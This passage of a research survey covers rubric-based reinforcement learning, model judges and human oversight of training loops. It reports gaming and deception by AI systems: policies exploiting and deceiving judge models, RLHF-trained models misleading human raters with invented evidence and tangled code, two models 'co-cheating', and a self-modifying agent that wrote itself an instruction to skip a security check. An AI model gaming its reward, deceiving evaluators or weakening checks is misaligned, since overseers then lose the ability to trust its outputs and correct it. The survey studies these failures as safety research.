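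| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training with the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Halving the maximum answer length recovered almost none, so length alone wasn't the cause. ProRubric did better than the weighted sum on both coverage and appropriateness.

But a single mark for the whole rubric did just as well, and it needs no groups or failure clauses. Gunjal and colleagues also found that an overall mark worked better than a weighted sum, and this experiment offers a reason.

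None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its level before training. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so a policy can raise its reward by adding material. The policy trained with ProRubric wrote answers averaging about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and scored the results, which could have favoured the method. Having a different model write the groups changed the appropriateness score by less than two points. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with known answers, the untrained model scored 65.2%. Training with the weighted sum lowered the score to 62.6%, while training with ProRubric left it at 65.1%, so ProRubric showed no gain in medical knowledge on this test.

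### Repairing the rubric

Regrouping criteria can't make up for one that nobody wrote. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria before the policy starts training. Their method, RubricArmor, has four steps:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric but contains a serious defect.
2. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
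3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are intact.

This repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row bring no change. In one example, the first rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric includes a criterion that catches the mistake.

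Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers with known preferences. Rubrics that a model wrote in one step favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The method works best when the attacker writes deliberately flawed answers. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one benchmark.

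They also trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, sometimes by a small margin. For example, Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 40.0% before training to 42.4% with RubricArmor and 42.2% with the next-best method.

GPT-4.1, the same model that the refusing Llama policy fooled, judged all of these results. Yang and colleagues call the good length-adjusted results indirect evidence of less reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* compared the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's throughout a run, but Yang and colleagues did not.

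A single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acted as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so the rubric still misses any defect that this model can't detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can also enter the rubric. The attacker gets only a few attempts at each prompt, whereas the policies trained with reasoning judges needed hundreds of steps, with more than a thousand answers in each, before their scores began to climb rapidly.

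That is a reason to keep revising the rubric during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) did this and tested whether the revisions have to follow the policy's progress. On HealthBench-Hard, the policy scored 8.8 with the original rubrics and 13.0 with rubrics revised as it trained. When the researchers restarted training with the final rubrics, it scored only 9.0. The final rubrics probably helped so little because each revision had addressed the mistakes the policy was making at the time.

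A revised rubric can still drift from what people value if models decide what counts as a defect. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instead uses expert writing as the standard in its method, RL-XAR (Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics). A rubric generator learns to write criteria that separate expert text from the model's current text as widely as possible, and this continues until the criteria no longer show a clear difference. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the writing model on the rubrics.

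The paper applied this to sections of academic papers, Wikipedia sections and continuations of prize-winning fiction, and reports large gains over the starting model in all three. The writer was Qwen3.5-27B, and the training judge was a much larger Qwen model.

Expert texts are easier to collect than expert-written rubrics because the experts have already published them. They also come from outside the training loop, so RL-XAR replaces a checker's ground truth with another kind of outside information. But closing the gap shows only that this generator and judge can no longer distinguish the model's texts from the experts', and a paper with wrong results can still read like an expert's. The researchers warn that the learned rubrics may be biased towards their own model and don't yet fully capture expert quality.

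### When the reference judge can be deceived

Models scored most of these improvements, and researchers have a reasonable argument for relying on their scores. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a constant bias in a reference judge shifts all its scores by the same amount, so it can't make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. When the two judges diverge in this way, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

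A falling reference score is good evidence of exploitation, but a rising one is weak evidence of quality. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, both judges' scores rose together because the same answers deceived them both. *Rubric Dropout* accepts part of this, noting that its comparisons would not hold under a bias that changes as the policy's answers change.

Checking the reference judge against people is a limited test, because the checks use ordinary answers, while training moves a policy towards unusual answers that its judge overrates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the reference judge for ProRubric, scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians on HealthBench answers, close to the average physician's 0.65. But on criteria about complex responses, it scored only 0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians. Its average agreement may therefore overstate how well it judges the long, detailed answers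 that rubric training produces.

Capable reference judges can also reach opposite conclusions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare the untrained Qwen3-4B's answers with those of the policies trained on a weighted sum. The judges saw no rubric and didn't know which model had written which answer. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

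| Type of task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

On science questions, one judge rated the training a nearly complete success and the other rated it a nearly complete failure. They also disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model in medicine, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%.

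A panel of judges from different companies reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. Both large judges that the Llama policy deceived, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, come from OpenAI, and a model from another developer might have rejected the answers. But a panel protects only against errors that its members don't share, and their agreement doesn't show whether they are all correct or all deceived.

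Tests with known answers avoid the problem but are too narrow to replace judges. For everything else, people have to make the final evaluation. Liu and colleagues discovered their policy's deception by reading its answers, and it was so blatant that reading a handful would have been enough. One wrong dose in an otherwise plausible treatment plan would be much harder to catch.

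## Do a judge's errors compound from round to round?

Training on a judge's verdicts takes many rounds, and each round starts from the model that the last one produced. A small error can therefore grow, in one of three ways:

- **A fixed error, exploited harder.** The judge never changes, but the policy produces more and more of the answers that the judge wrongly accepts.
- **An inherited error.** The judge does change, because developers retrain it on earlier verdicts or because the policy does its own judging. Each judge can then pass its mistakes on to the next.
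- **Lost variety.** Rare kinds of good answer disappear from the training data, even if the judge is right about the answers that remain.

All three can produce a rising reward and falling quality, but they have different remedies.

### Repeated filtering with a fixed judge

A small calculation shows how far a fixed error can spread. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are good, 69% are bad in ordinary ways, and 1% are exploits, which are bad answers that usually fool the judge. The judge accepts 70% of the good answers, 5% of the ordinary bad ones, and 98% of the exploits. After each round, the policy learns to reproduce exactly the mix of answers the judge accepted.

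Each round multiplies the number of good answers by 0.70 and the number of exploits by 0.98, so the odds of an exploit against a good answer grow by a factor of 0.98/0.70 = 1.4. After n rounds they are

exploits / good answers = 1.4ⁿ / 30

| Rounds completed | Good | Ordinary bad | Exploits | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 25% |
| 1 | 82.6% | 13.6% | 3.9% | 62% |
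| 2 | 92.8% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 71% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 74% |
| 10 | 50.9% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 84% |
| 11 | 42.6% | 0.0% | 57.4% | 86% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 97% |

The first two rounds remove almost all the ordinary bad answers. After that, the remaining answers are mostly good answers and exploits, and the judge accepts exploits at a higher rate. Exploits outnumber good answers after 11 rounds. The acceptance rate rises the whole time, and it is all that a developer without ground truth would see.

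*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a general condition for when training goes wrong like this. If p is the share of bad answers, then under GRPO it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / σ(p)) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the acceptance rate for good answers minus the acceptance rate for bad ones. Everything except J is positive, so bad answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below.

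In the example, J starts at 0.64 and falls to 0.44 after one round and −0.14 after two, when the share of good answers begins to fall. The judge hasn't changed, but most of the remaining bad answers are now exploits. J measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to later rounds.

Real errors don't always spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming tasks with weak test suites that accepted some faulty programs but still had a J well above zero. In one of three model families, the share of wrongly accepted programs drifted down. In the other two it stayed flat, even in a follow-up that trained for twice as long. However, the average doesn't show that close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

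A fixed error spreads as it does in the example only if the judge accepts some kind of bad answer more often than good ones and the policy can produce that kind. Otherwise, according to *Checking the Checkers*, random errors mostly delay learning, and systematic errors cause gradual or limited damage.

The example also has only three kinds of answer, so the policy can never discover a better answer or a new exploit. In real training, the policy doesn't copy the accepted answers exactly, and what it learns from one question affects its answers to others. The example leaves out GRPO's push against rejected answers and its limit on drift.

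Chance also matters. If the policy writes only 100 answers in the first round, there is a 37% chance that none of them is an exploit, and in this model exploits would then never appear. A rare kind of good answer can disappear in the same way.

### A judge that learns from its own verdicts

Now suppose developers retrain the judge after every round, using the answers it accepted as examples of good work. For simplicity, assume the judge's rejection rate for each kind of answer falls by a percentage equal to that kind's share of the accepted answers. Good answers make up 82.6% of what the judge accepts in the first round, so its rejection rate for them falls by 82.6%, from 30% to about 5%.

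At first this helps. After three rounds, exploits make up 4.5% of the answers, compared with 8.4% under the fixed judge, and their share then slowly declines. The judge has been trained mostly on good answers, so it no longer favors exploits. But by the third round it accepts 97% of all answers, so it filters out very little, and many of the remaining exploits will stay.

The timing of the retraining matters because, under this rule, retraining reinforces whatever the judge already accepts most. If it begins after 15 rounds with the fixed judge, exploits already make up 84% of the answers. Their share reaches 93% in three more rounds, and the judge learns to accept nearly all of them.

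*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) proves a related result for models that filter their own training data. If the model accepts its own output readily enough, the process becomes ordinary self-training without a filter. The paper's experiments started with SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote a pool of programs, a review policy selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those.

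Some review policies imitated human review by using fixed criteria that didn't depend on the model, and useful ones slowed the decline compared with no review. When the model reviewed its own code, its standards changed along with its output. Those reviews could become more favourable while the code got worse, according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-modifying systems.

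The survey describes a similar failure in a system that improved its skills and its evaluation metric together. After the researchers removed the fixed reference points from the evaluation, a metric for written reports passed nearly every report.

An inherited error can also persist after its cause is gone. Pu and colleagues describe another experiment, in which an agent that could rewrite its own instructions practised on tampered tasks. It added a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further self-improvement on clean tasks.

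Two models that train each other can come to share mistakes. *False Frontiers* (2026) studied search agents in which one model writes questions and answers from source documents and another learns to solve them. The solver's results determine the question writer's reward. As training went on, the reward rose together with the share of questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer. The paper calls this "co-cheating". Better labelling reduced it only partly and required six extra model outputs for each candidate question.

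Retraining a judge on its own selections can also work. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), an 11-billion-parameter judge of images and text improved over four rounds. The share of generated examples it kept for training rose from 19% to 43%. This rise could equally mean that the judge was becoming too lenient, as in the calculation above, but separate tests supported the improvement. On one judging benchmark, the final judge was comparable to Claude 3.5 and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, people preferred the later reasoning in 55% of cases and the earlier reasoning in 10%.

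Four rounds may be too few for slow-growing errors to show. In the example with a fixed judge, 89% of the answers are still good after four rounds. DeepSeekMath-V2 also retrains its judge, but it uses repeated analyses and checks to label new proofs, so the judge isn't trained simply on its own initial judgments.

### Majority voting as the reward

Majority voting changes the judge at every step because the standard is whichever answer the policy currently gives most often. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each mathematics problem 32 times. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The researchers updated the policy after every 16 problems and compared the results with those from training on the true answers.

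They trained on three collections of problems and tested on separate competition problems:

| Training problems | Number | Result with majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Past problems from the AIME competition | 919 | Comparable to training on true answers |
| MATH | 12,000 | Comparable at first, but collapsed after more than two passes through the data |
| DAPO, a harder collection | 17,398 | Kept pace at first, peaked at 400–600 steps, then collapsed |

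On all three, accuracy roughly doubled before any decline. On DAPO, accuracy peaked at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached.

The collapse was sudden. The reward jumped just as accuracy on the test problems fell, and the policy moved sharply away from the original model. Its outputs became nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward, because every answer gets full marks when all 32 agree, even if the answer has nothing to do with the problem.

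The original model then voted on every problem in advance, and the policy trained on those fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and the results were about as good as with constantly updated votes. This is the clearest evidence here that the changing labels caused the collapse. The fixed labels contained the original model's mistakes, but those mistakes couldn't compound as the policy changed.

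Two other remedies worked. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a held-out 1% of the DAPO problems with true answers, since accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. The other was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which prevented a collapse through three passes and nearly matched training on the full collection with true answers. Choosing the problems on which the model's answers agreed most often also worked and required no true answers. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that policies exploited judges only on hard problems.

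Training on a very small set of problems also seems to be safe. When the researchers trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and tested on the same problems, accuracy levelled off without collapsing. They suspect that the policy quickly settled on an answer to each problem, after which every attempt gave the same answer and there was nothing more to learn. With thousands of problems, new ones keep pushing the policy towards a single answer that works for all of them.

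*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports the same early success and later collapse when rewards come from the model itself, but finds that small datasets prevent the collapse. It attributes both the gains and the collapse to sharpening, in which training makes the answers a model already favours more likely. The number of steps before a model collapses predicts how much it will gain from reinforcement learning.

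The early gains call for some caution because all the majority-vote experiments used one model, from the Qwen2.5-Math family. Models in that family can also improve with random rewards, so the accuracy of the votes may not explain all of the gains.

### Where repeated training ends up

The collapse under majority voting shows where a loop can end when the judge changes with the policy. With a fixed judge, the estimate in the linear regression model of Yi and colleagues converges to θ_c, the judge's own approximation of the true coefficients. Their main result limits the average squared distance that remains between θ_c and the estimate after k rounds, θ_k:

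E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

Because ρ is between 0 and 1, the starting estimate θ_0 has less influence each round. The noise also disappears if the number of accepted examples grows without limit.

A one-dimensional example shows why the early rounds can be misleading. Suppose the true value is 0, the judge's value for it is 1, and the first estimate is −2. If each round removes 30% of the remaining distance to the judge's value, the next four estimates are −1.1, −0.47, −0.03 and 0.28, and later ones approach 1. The error falls from 2 to 0.03 in three rounds because the truth happens to lie between the first estimate and the judge's value, and then it climbs back towards 1.

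The model's final error equals the judge's error, so in the long run the model improves only if the judge was closer to the truth than the model was at the start. Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases. With an unbiased judge, the model converges to the truth. With a slightly biased one, it improves at first and then levels off or gets worse. With a badly biased one, it ends up worse than it began.

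Without a judge, nothing pulls the estimate in any direction. Large samples can keep the errors bounded, but the model has no source of lasting improvement. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated training on synthetic data as a random walk. It calculates how much new data each round needs to prevent collapse, and finds that a large bias in the estimates makes collapse happen much sooner.

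Yi and colleagues' image experiment fits their theory. They trained several judges on different numbers of real digits. Stronger judges produced larger improvements, and with weaker ones progress stopped early or reversed. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the best self-trained generator scored 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all the real images.

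They attribute part of that remaining difference to lost variety. The original 500 images limited what the generator could draw, and the judge was more likely to reject forms of a digit that were hard for the generator to produce.

They also trained a 135-million-parameter language model over 15 rounds to summarise news articles. Its score rose and then levelled off with a filter, but hardly changed without one. The filter chose summaries by comparing them with human-written references, so it was close to a checker, and the experiment didn't test a biased judge. Since the score still levelled off, a plateau alone doesn't prove that a judge is biased.

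The regression model assumes that one correct set of coefficients exists, but Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single "true model" to converge to. For an open-ended task, the theory supports the more modest expectation that the judge's own standard increasingly determines the result.

### Is model collapse an outdated worry?

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models that train repeatedly on their own output or that of earlier models. Rare facts and styles usually disappear first because few of the generated examples contain them. Each new model trains on fewer still, and eventually on none.

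In the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Nathan Lambert, who researches language model training, calls this worry outdated. He says collapse mostly happens in loops where one model trains on its own unfiltered output. Developers can avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different teachers, removing duplicates, and filtering strictly for quality. The widespread use of synthetic data in leading models supports this view.

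Experiments support it too. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained a model on arithmetic answers generated by another model. Without a checker, the new model did worse than the one that generated its data, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the old model was trained on. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the old one once the checker reached about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect selection.

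Keeping old data has also prevented collapse in several kinds of model, including language models. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reviews the experiments, in which each new model trained on the original real data plus the synthetic data from every earlier round.

Lambert's remedies mainly address lost variety, not exploitable judges. On non-verifiable tasks, the strict quality filter is a judge too, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Different teachers help only if they don't share the error. Lambert also describes preference data from models as low in noise but high in bias. In the fixed-judge example, there is no noise, and bias alone lets exploits take over.

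Mixing in good answers from outside does help against exploits, but it may take a lot of them. In the example, suppose a share m of every round's training data consists of good answers that people wrote or checked. Exploits can spread only if (1 − m) × 1.4 is greater than 1:

| Share of good outside answers | Exploits in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 29% or more | 0% |

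The threshold depends on how much more often the judge accepts exploits than good answers. If it accepted exploits only 5% more often, about 5% outside data would be enough. Finding enough outside answers is easy for school mathematics but expensive for medical advice or research plans, where experts have to write or check each one.

### The older debate about amplification

Researchers argued about compounding errors in IDA before anyone had trained a language model on rubrics. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a critique of IDA in 2018, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. They discussed alignment, meaning whether a system pursues what people want, in systems far more capable than today's judges.

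Yudkowsky's first objection was that a system built from aligned parts need not be aligned. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules that produce fluent Chinese replies. Even if the whole system understands Chinese, the person doesn't, so they can't make the replies express their own wishes. Similarly, if thousands of well-meaning agents each handle a small piece of a problem and none understands the overall plan, their good intentions may have no effect on it.

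Christiano replied that systems become misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures, and that he wasn't relying on the principle that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat the process. He agreed that aligned agents can still carry out harmful optimisation together, and that amplification works only if they can avoid it.

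Yudkowsky also worried about combinations that search for whatever their members approve of. He expected a system much smarter than its human judges to manipulate them into approving, and Christiano accepted that this kind of optimisation would defeat the purpose. The exploits in rubric training are a mild version of the same problem, but they don't require a policy smarter than its judge. Policies with only a few billion parameters have learned to deceive larger models.

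Another of Yudkowsky's examples anticipates the results on convergence. He imagined a Go program whose moves improve somewhat when it thinks for longer, and a second program trained to reproduce the result of that longer thinking. Repeating this won't improve the play indefinitely, because the program has no outside measure of how well it plays. It can only approach the conclusions it would have reached by itself. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a serious problem, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

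In both this argument and Yi and colleagues' theory, the result depends on the standard built into the process. Christiano was optimistic about that standard because he imagined people reasoning carefully over a long time. A fixed judge model with a short rubric gives much less reason for optimism.

The debate also covered distillation, which some readers of the proposal thought would be the hardest step to make safe. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but he doubted that training could produce one. He asked how quickly the guarantee would weaken as the copy became less exact. As an example, he said it is easy to test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. Training on the easy test could leave hidden behaviour in place, and later rounds would copy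 it.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He proposed that a smarter, amplified overseer examine each new agent with some access to its internal reasoning, and that researchers develop ways to find the situations where an agent is most likely to behave badly. He hoped that imperfect copies would then be less capable without being dangerous. But he called both tasks hard and said he would largely lose hope in the approach if either proved impossible.

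Most current judges fall short of this proposal because they read only the answer and don't get smarter as the policy improves. Yudkowsky doubted that many limited agents could together understand something deeply. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far people can break thinking into smaller pieces. He suggested finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiments.

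## Can human raters keep the loop on target?

Christiano's optimism about amplification depended on people reasoning carefully and having plenty of time. Most raters have only a few minutes per answer, and the policy they are rating has trained on what raters tend to approve. How much raters can correct depends on where in the loop they work.

### Where people can enter the loop

People can rate the policy's answers, write the rubrics, audit the judge's verdicts, or judge answers with help from a model. These roles differ in cost and in the errors they can catch:

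| Role | Cost grows with | Can catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating answers | Number of answers | Faults that nobody listed in advance | Errors that look right in the time allowed |
| Writing rubrics | Number of prompts | Mistakes and omissions that an expert can foresee | New kinds of fault, and a judge that misapplies the rubric |
| Auditing the judge | Size of the sample | Frequent errors by the judge | Rare exploits, and answers that fool the auditor too |
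| Judging with a model's help | Number of answers and model calls | Errors that are hard to find unaided | Errors that the model shares |

Having people rate every answer is too expensive for large training runs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid raters $1.50 to $3 for a three-minute evaluation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO and no worked examples, wrote 512 answers per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. At those rates, rating them all would cost $8 million to $16 million and take about 266,000 hours. Developers therefore usually collect a limited set of ratings and train a reward model to predict them, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Physician-written rubrics also save work because one rubric can be used to grade every answer to a prompt.

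Auditing the judges takes the least human effort. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) used Claude models to label 51,279 messages in tests of how well AI agents work with a teammate. Two people then labelled 40 messages without seeing the judges' labels, and chose the same label for 33 of them. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 68% to 91%.

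Small audits are even less useful against rare exploits. If 1% of a policy's answers are exploits, a random sample of 40 has a 67% chance of containing none, and a sample of about 300 brings that down to 5%. Reading the highest-scoring answers is more efficient, because exploits collect there as training goes on, but it works only if the auditor can recognise a bad answer.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

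Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes bad answers harder for people to recognise. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure the raters' mistakes. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, another model of that size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a general reward model, learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers, and another on a reward model that predicted human ratings of arguments like these. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that raters mostly wrote a few simple tests.

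People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. The reading task had 35 raters, who got three minutes per answer, and the programming task had 10 students, who got ten minutes and could run the code. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
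|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test the raters thought of, even when it failed more of the official tests.

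A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025), casts doubt on how much ordinary RLHF had to do with this. It reports that the original code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the stories and could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible.

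Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, using full stories and the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the stories short, as in the original, but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the failure to learn, but not all of the difference between the two experiments.

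They didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment, where the length limit cut off roughly a third of the problems. The raters' mistakes were real, so a policy can learn to persuade people of wrong answers. We don't yet know how often this happens when the reward model has enough information to tell right from wrong. Like the faulty reward model, raters of open-ended work often lack that information, because they don't have time to check the claims in, for example, a research plan.

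### When experts disagree

Expertise doesn't guarantee a clear standard either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) builds a benchmark from experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research, a task with no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. The researchers scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

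Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals agreed with those of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only for preferences held with strong confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

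They estimate that people agree with these labels 77% of the time, taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher who hadn't discussed it with the person behind the label. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement measured directly was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Most others were near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

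Fable 5's mistakes came partly from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A judge with this bias would train a policy to write proposals that stick closely to the question, whether or not the research was worth doing.

To produce the labels, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes discussing every group of five questions. This added up to about 90 hours of expert time, or one hour for each pair in the benchmark, but only about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

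A model that scores low on *TASTE* disagrees with these experts, but its judgment may still be good. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a related skill by its results. A model planned experiments on eight AI research problems, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the score depended on how much computation the model needed to match the best human expert. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that expert. Planning experiments on a set problem is a narrower skill than deciding which safety research is worth doing. But the comparison shows that when a model and an expert disagree about a proposal, human labels can't settle which is right, and nobody knows until someone does the research.

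### Judging with a model's help

A model can help a rater by pointing out possible errors, as an assistant does in recursive reward modelling. Research on such critiques predates rubric training. *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), for example, applied them to code. Wen and colleagues observed that most research on AI help for raters hadn't tested it on the subtle, misleading errors that training on approval encourages.

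A model can also divide the question, which is closer to IDA. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online:

1. The model splits a question into subtasks, nearly nine on average.
2. It answers each subtask and states its confidence from 0 to 1.
3. People answer the subtasks on which its confidence is below 0.8.
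4. The model combines all the answers into a final one.

The researchers tried this on 191 questions from eight datasets, chosen because the model was least sure of them. The results depended heavily on the type of question:

| Questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Looking up facts (FACTS Search) | +10 points |
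| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 points |

Delegation worked when a question could be split into independent parts. When the task was to detect deception, the model split up the conversation's subject matter and lost track of the task. Given a conversation with an AI system about gardening, it wrote subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously. A person could answer every subtask correctly without ever considering deception.

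Most of these datasets contributed only about 10 to 30 questions, so a few answers could change the figures considerably. On QuALITY, which improved most, the model passed only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, so most of the gain must have come from splitting the question rather than from human judgment. The raters were laypeople, and experts might have prevented the loss on GPQA.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, repaired the lost purpose in a larger follow-up. Their model had to state the overall objective before splitting a task and explain how each subtask served it. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. Some raters worked alone, some used the revised delegation with Gemini, and others chose from three answers suggested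 by Claude Sonnet. Each figure in the table is the accuracy of a committee of three raters, without help and then with it:

| Type of help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Revised delegation (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

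The overall figures barely changed, but people with help were much worse at correcting the model. They also approved dangerous plans more often. People without help recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 84.9% for those with delegation and 81.2% for those with suggested answers. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between groups don't establish that the help caused the differences.

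One likely reason is that delegation left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most raters reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. When the model suggested several answers, raters often missed a correct one that it had ranked lower. On one deception dataset, when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a suggestion picked the right one, even though the suggestions were listed in random order.

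People are still worth including because they make different mistakes from models. Their errors overlapped less with a model's than Sonnet's and Gemini's did with each other. If someone could always tell whether to trust the committee or Sonnet, accuracy would reach 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But choosing between them is hard. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the two alone.

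### Why IDA depends more on human judgment

In training with a checker, a person who reviews the policy's answers is an extra safeguard. If the reviewer approves a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, the answer still earns no reward because it doesn't match the answer key. In IDA, the objective comes from H's judgment, so H's mistakes become part of it, and H' repeats them on far more questions than H ever sees.

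The lost question about deception is the kind of failure Yudkowsky predicted, in which every part works as intended but nobody understands the whole. A model split the question in Xu and colleagues' experiment, so the result doesn't show that a person would have made the same mistake. But X may eventually help choose the subquestions in IDA too. The 2018 experiments couldn't reveal this problem because their fixed rules guaranteed that the subanswers would combine into an answer to the original question.

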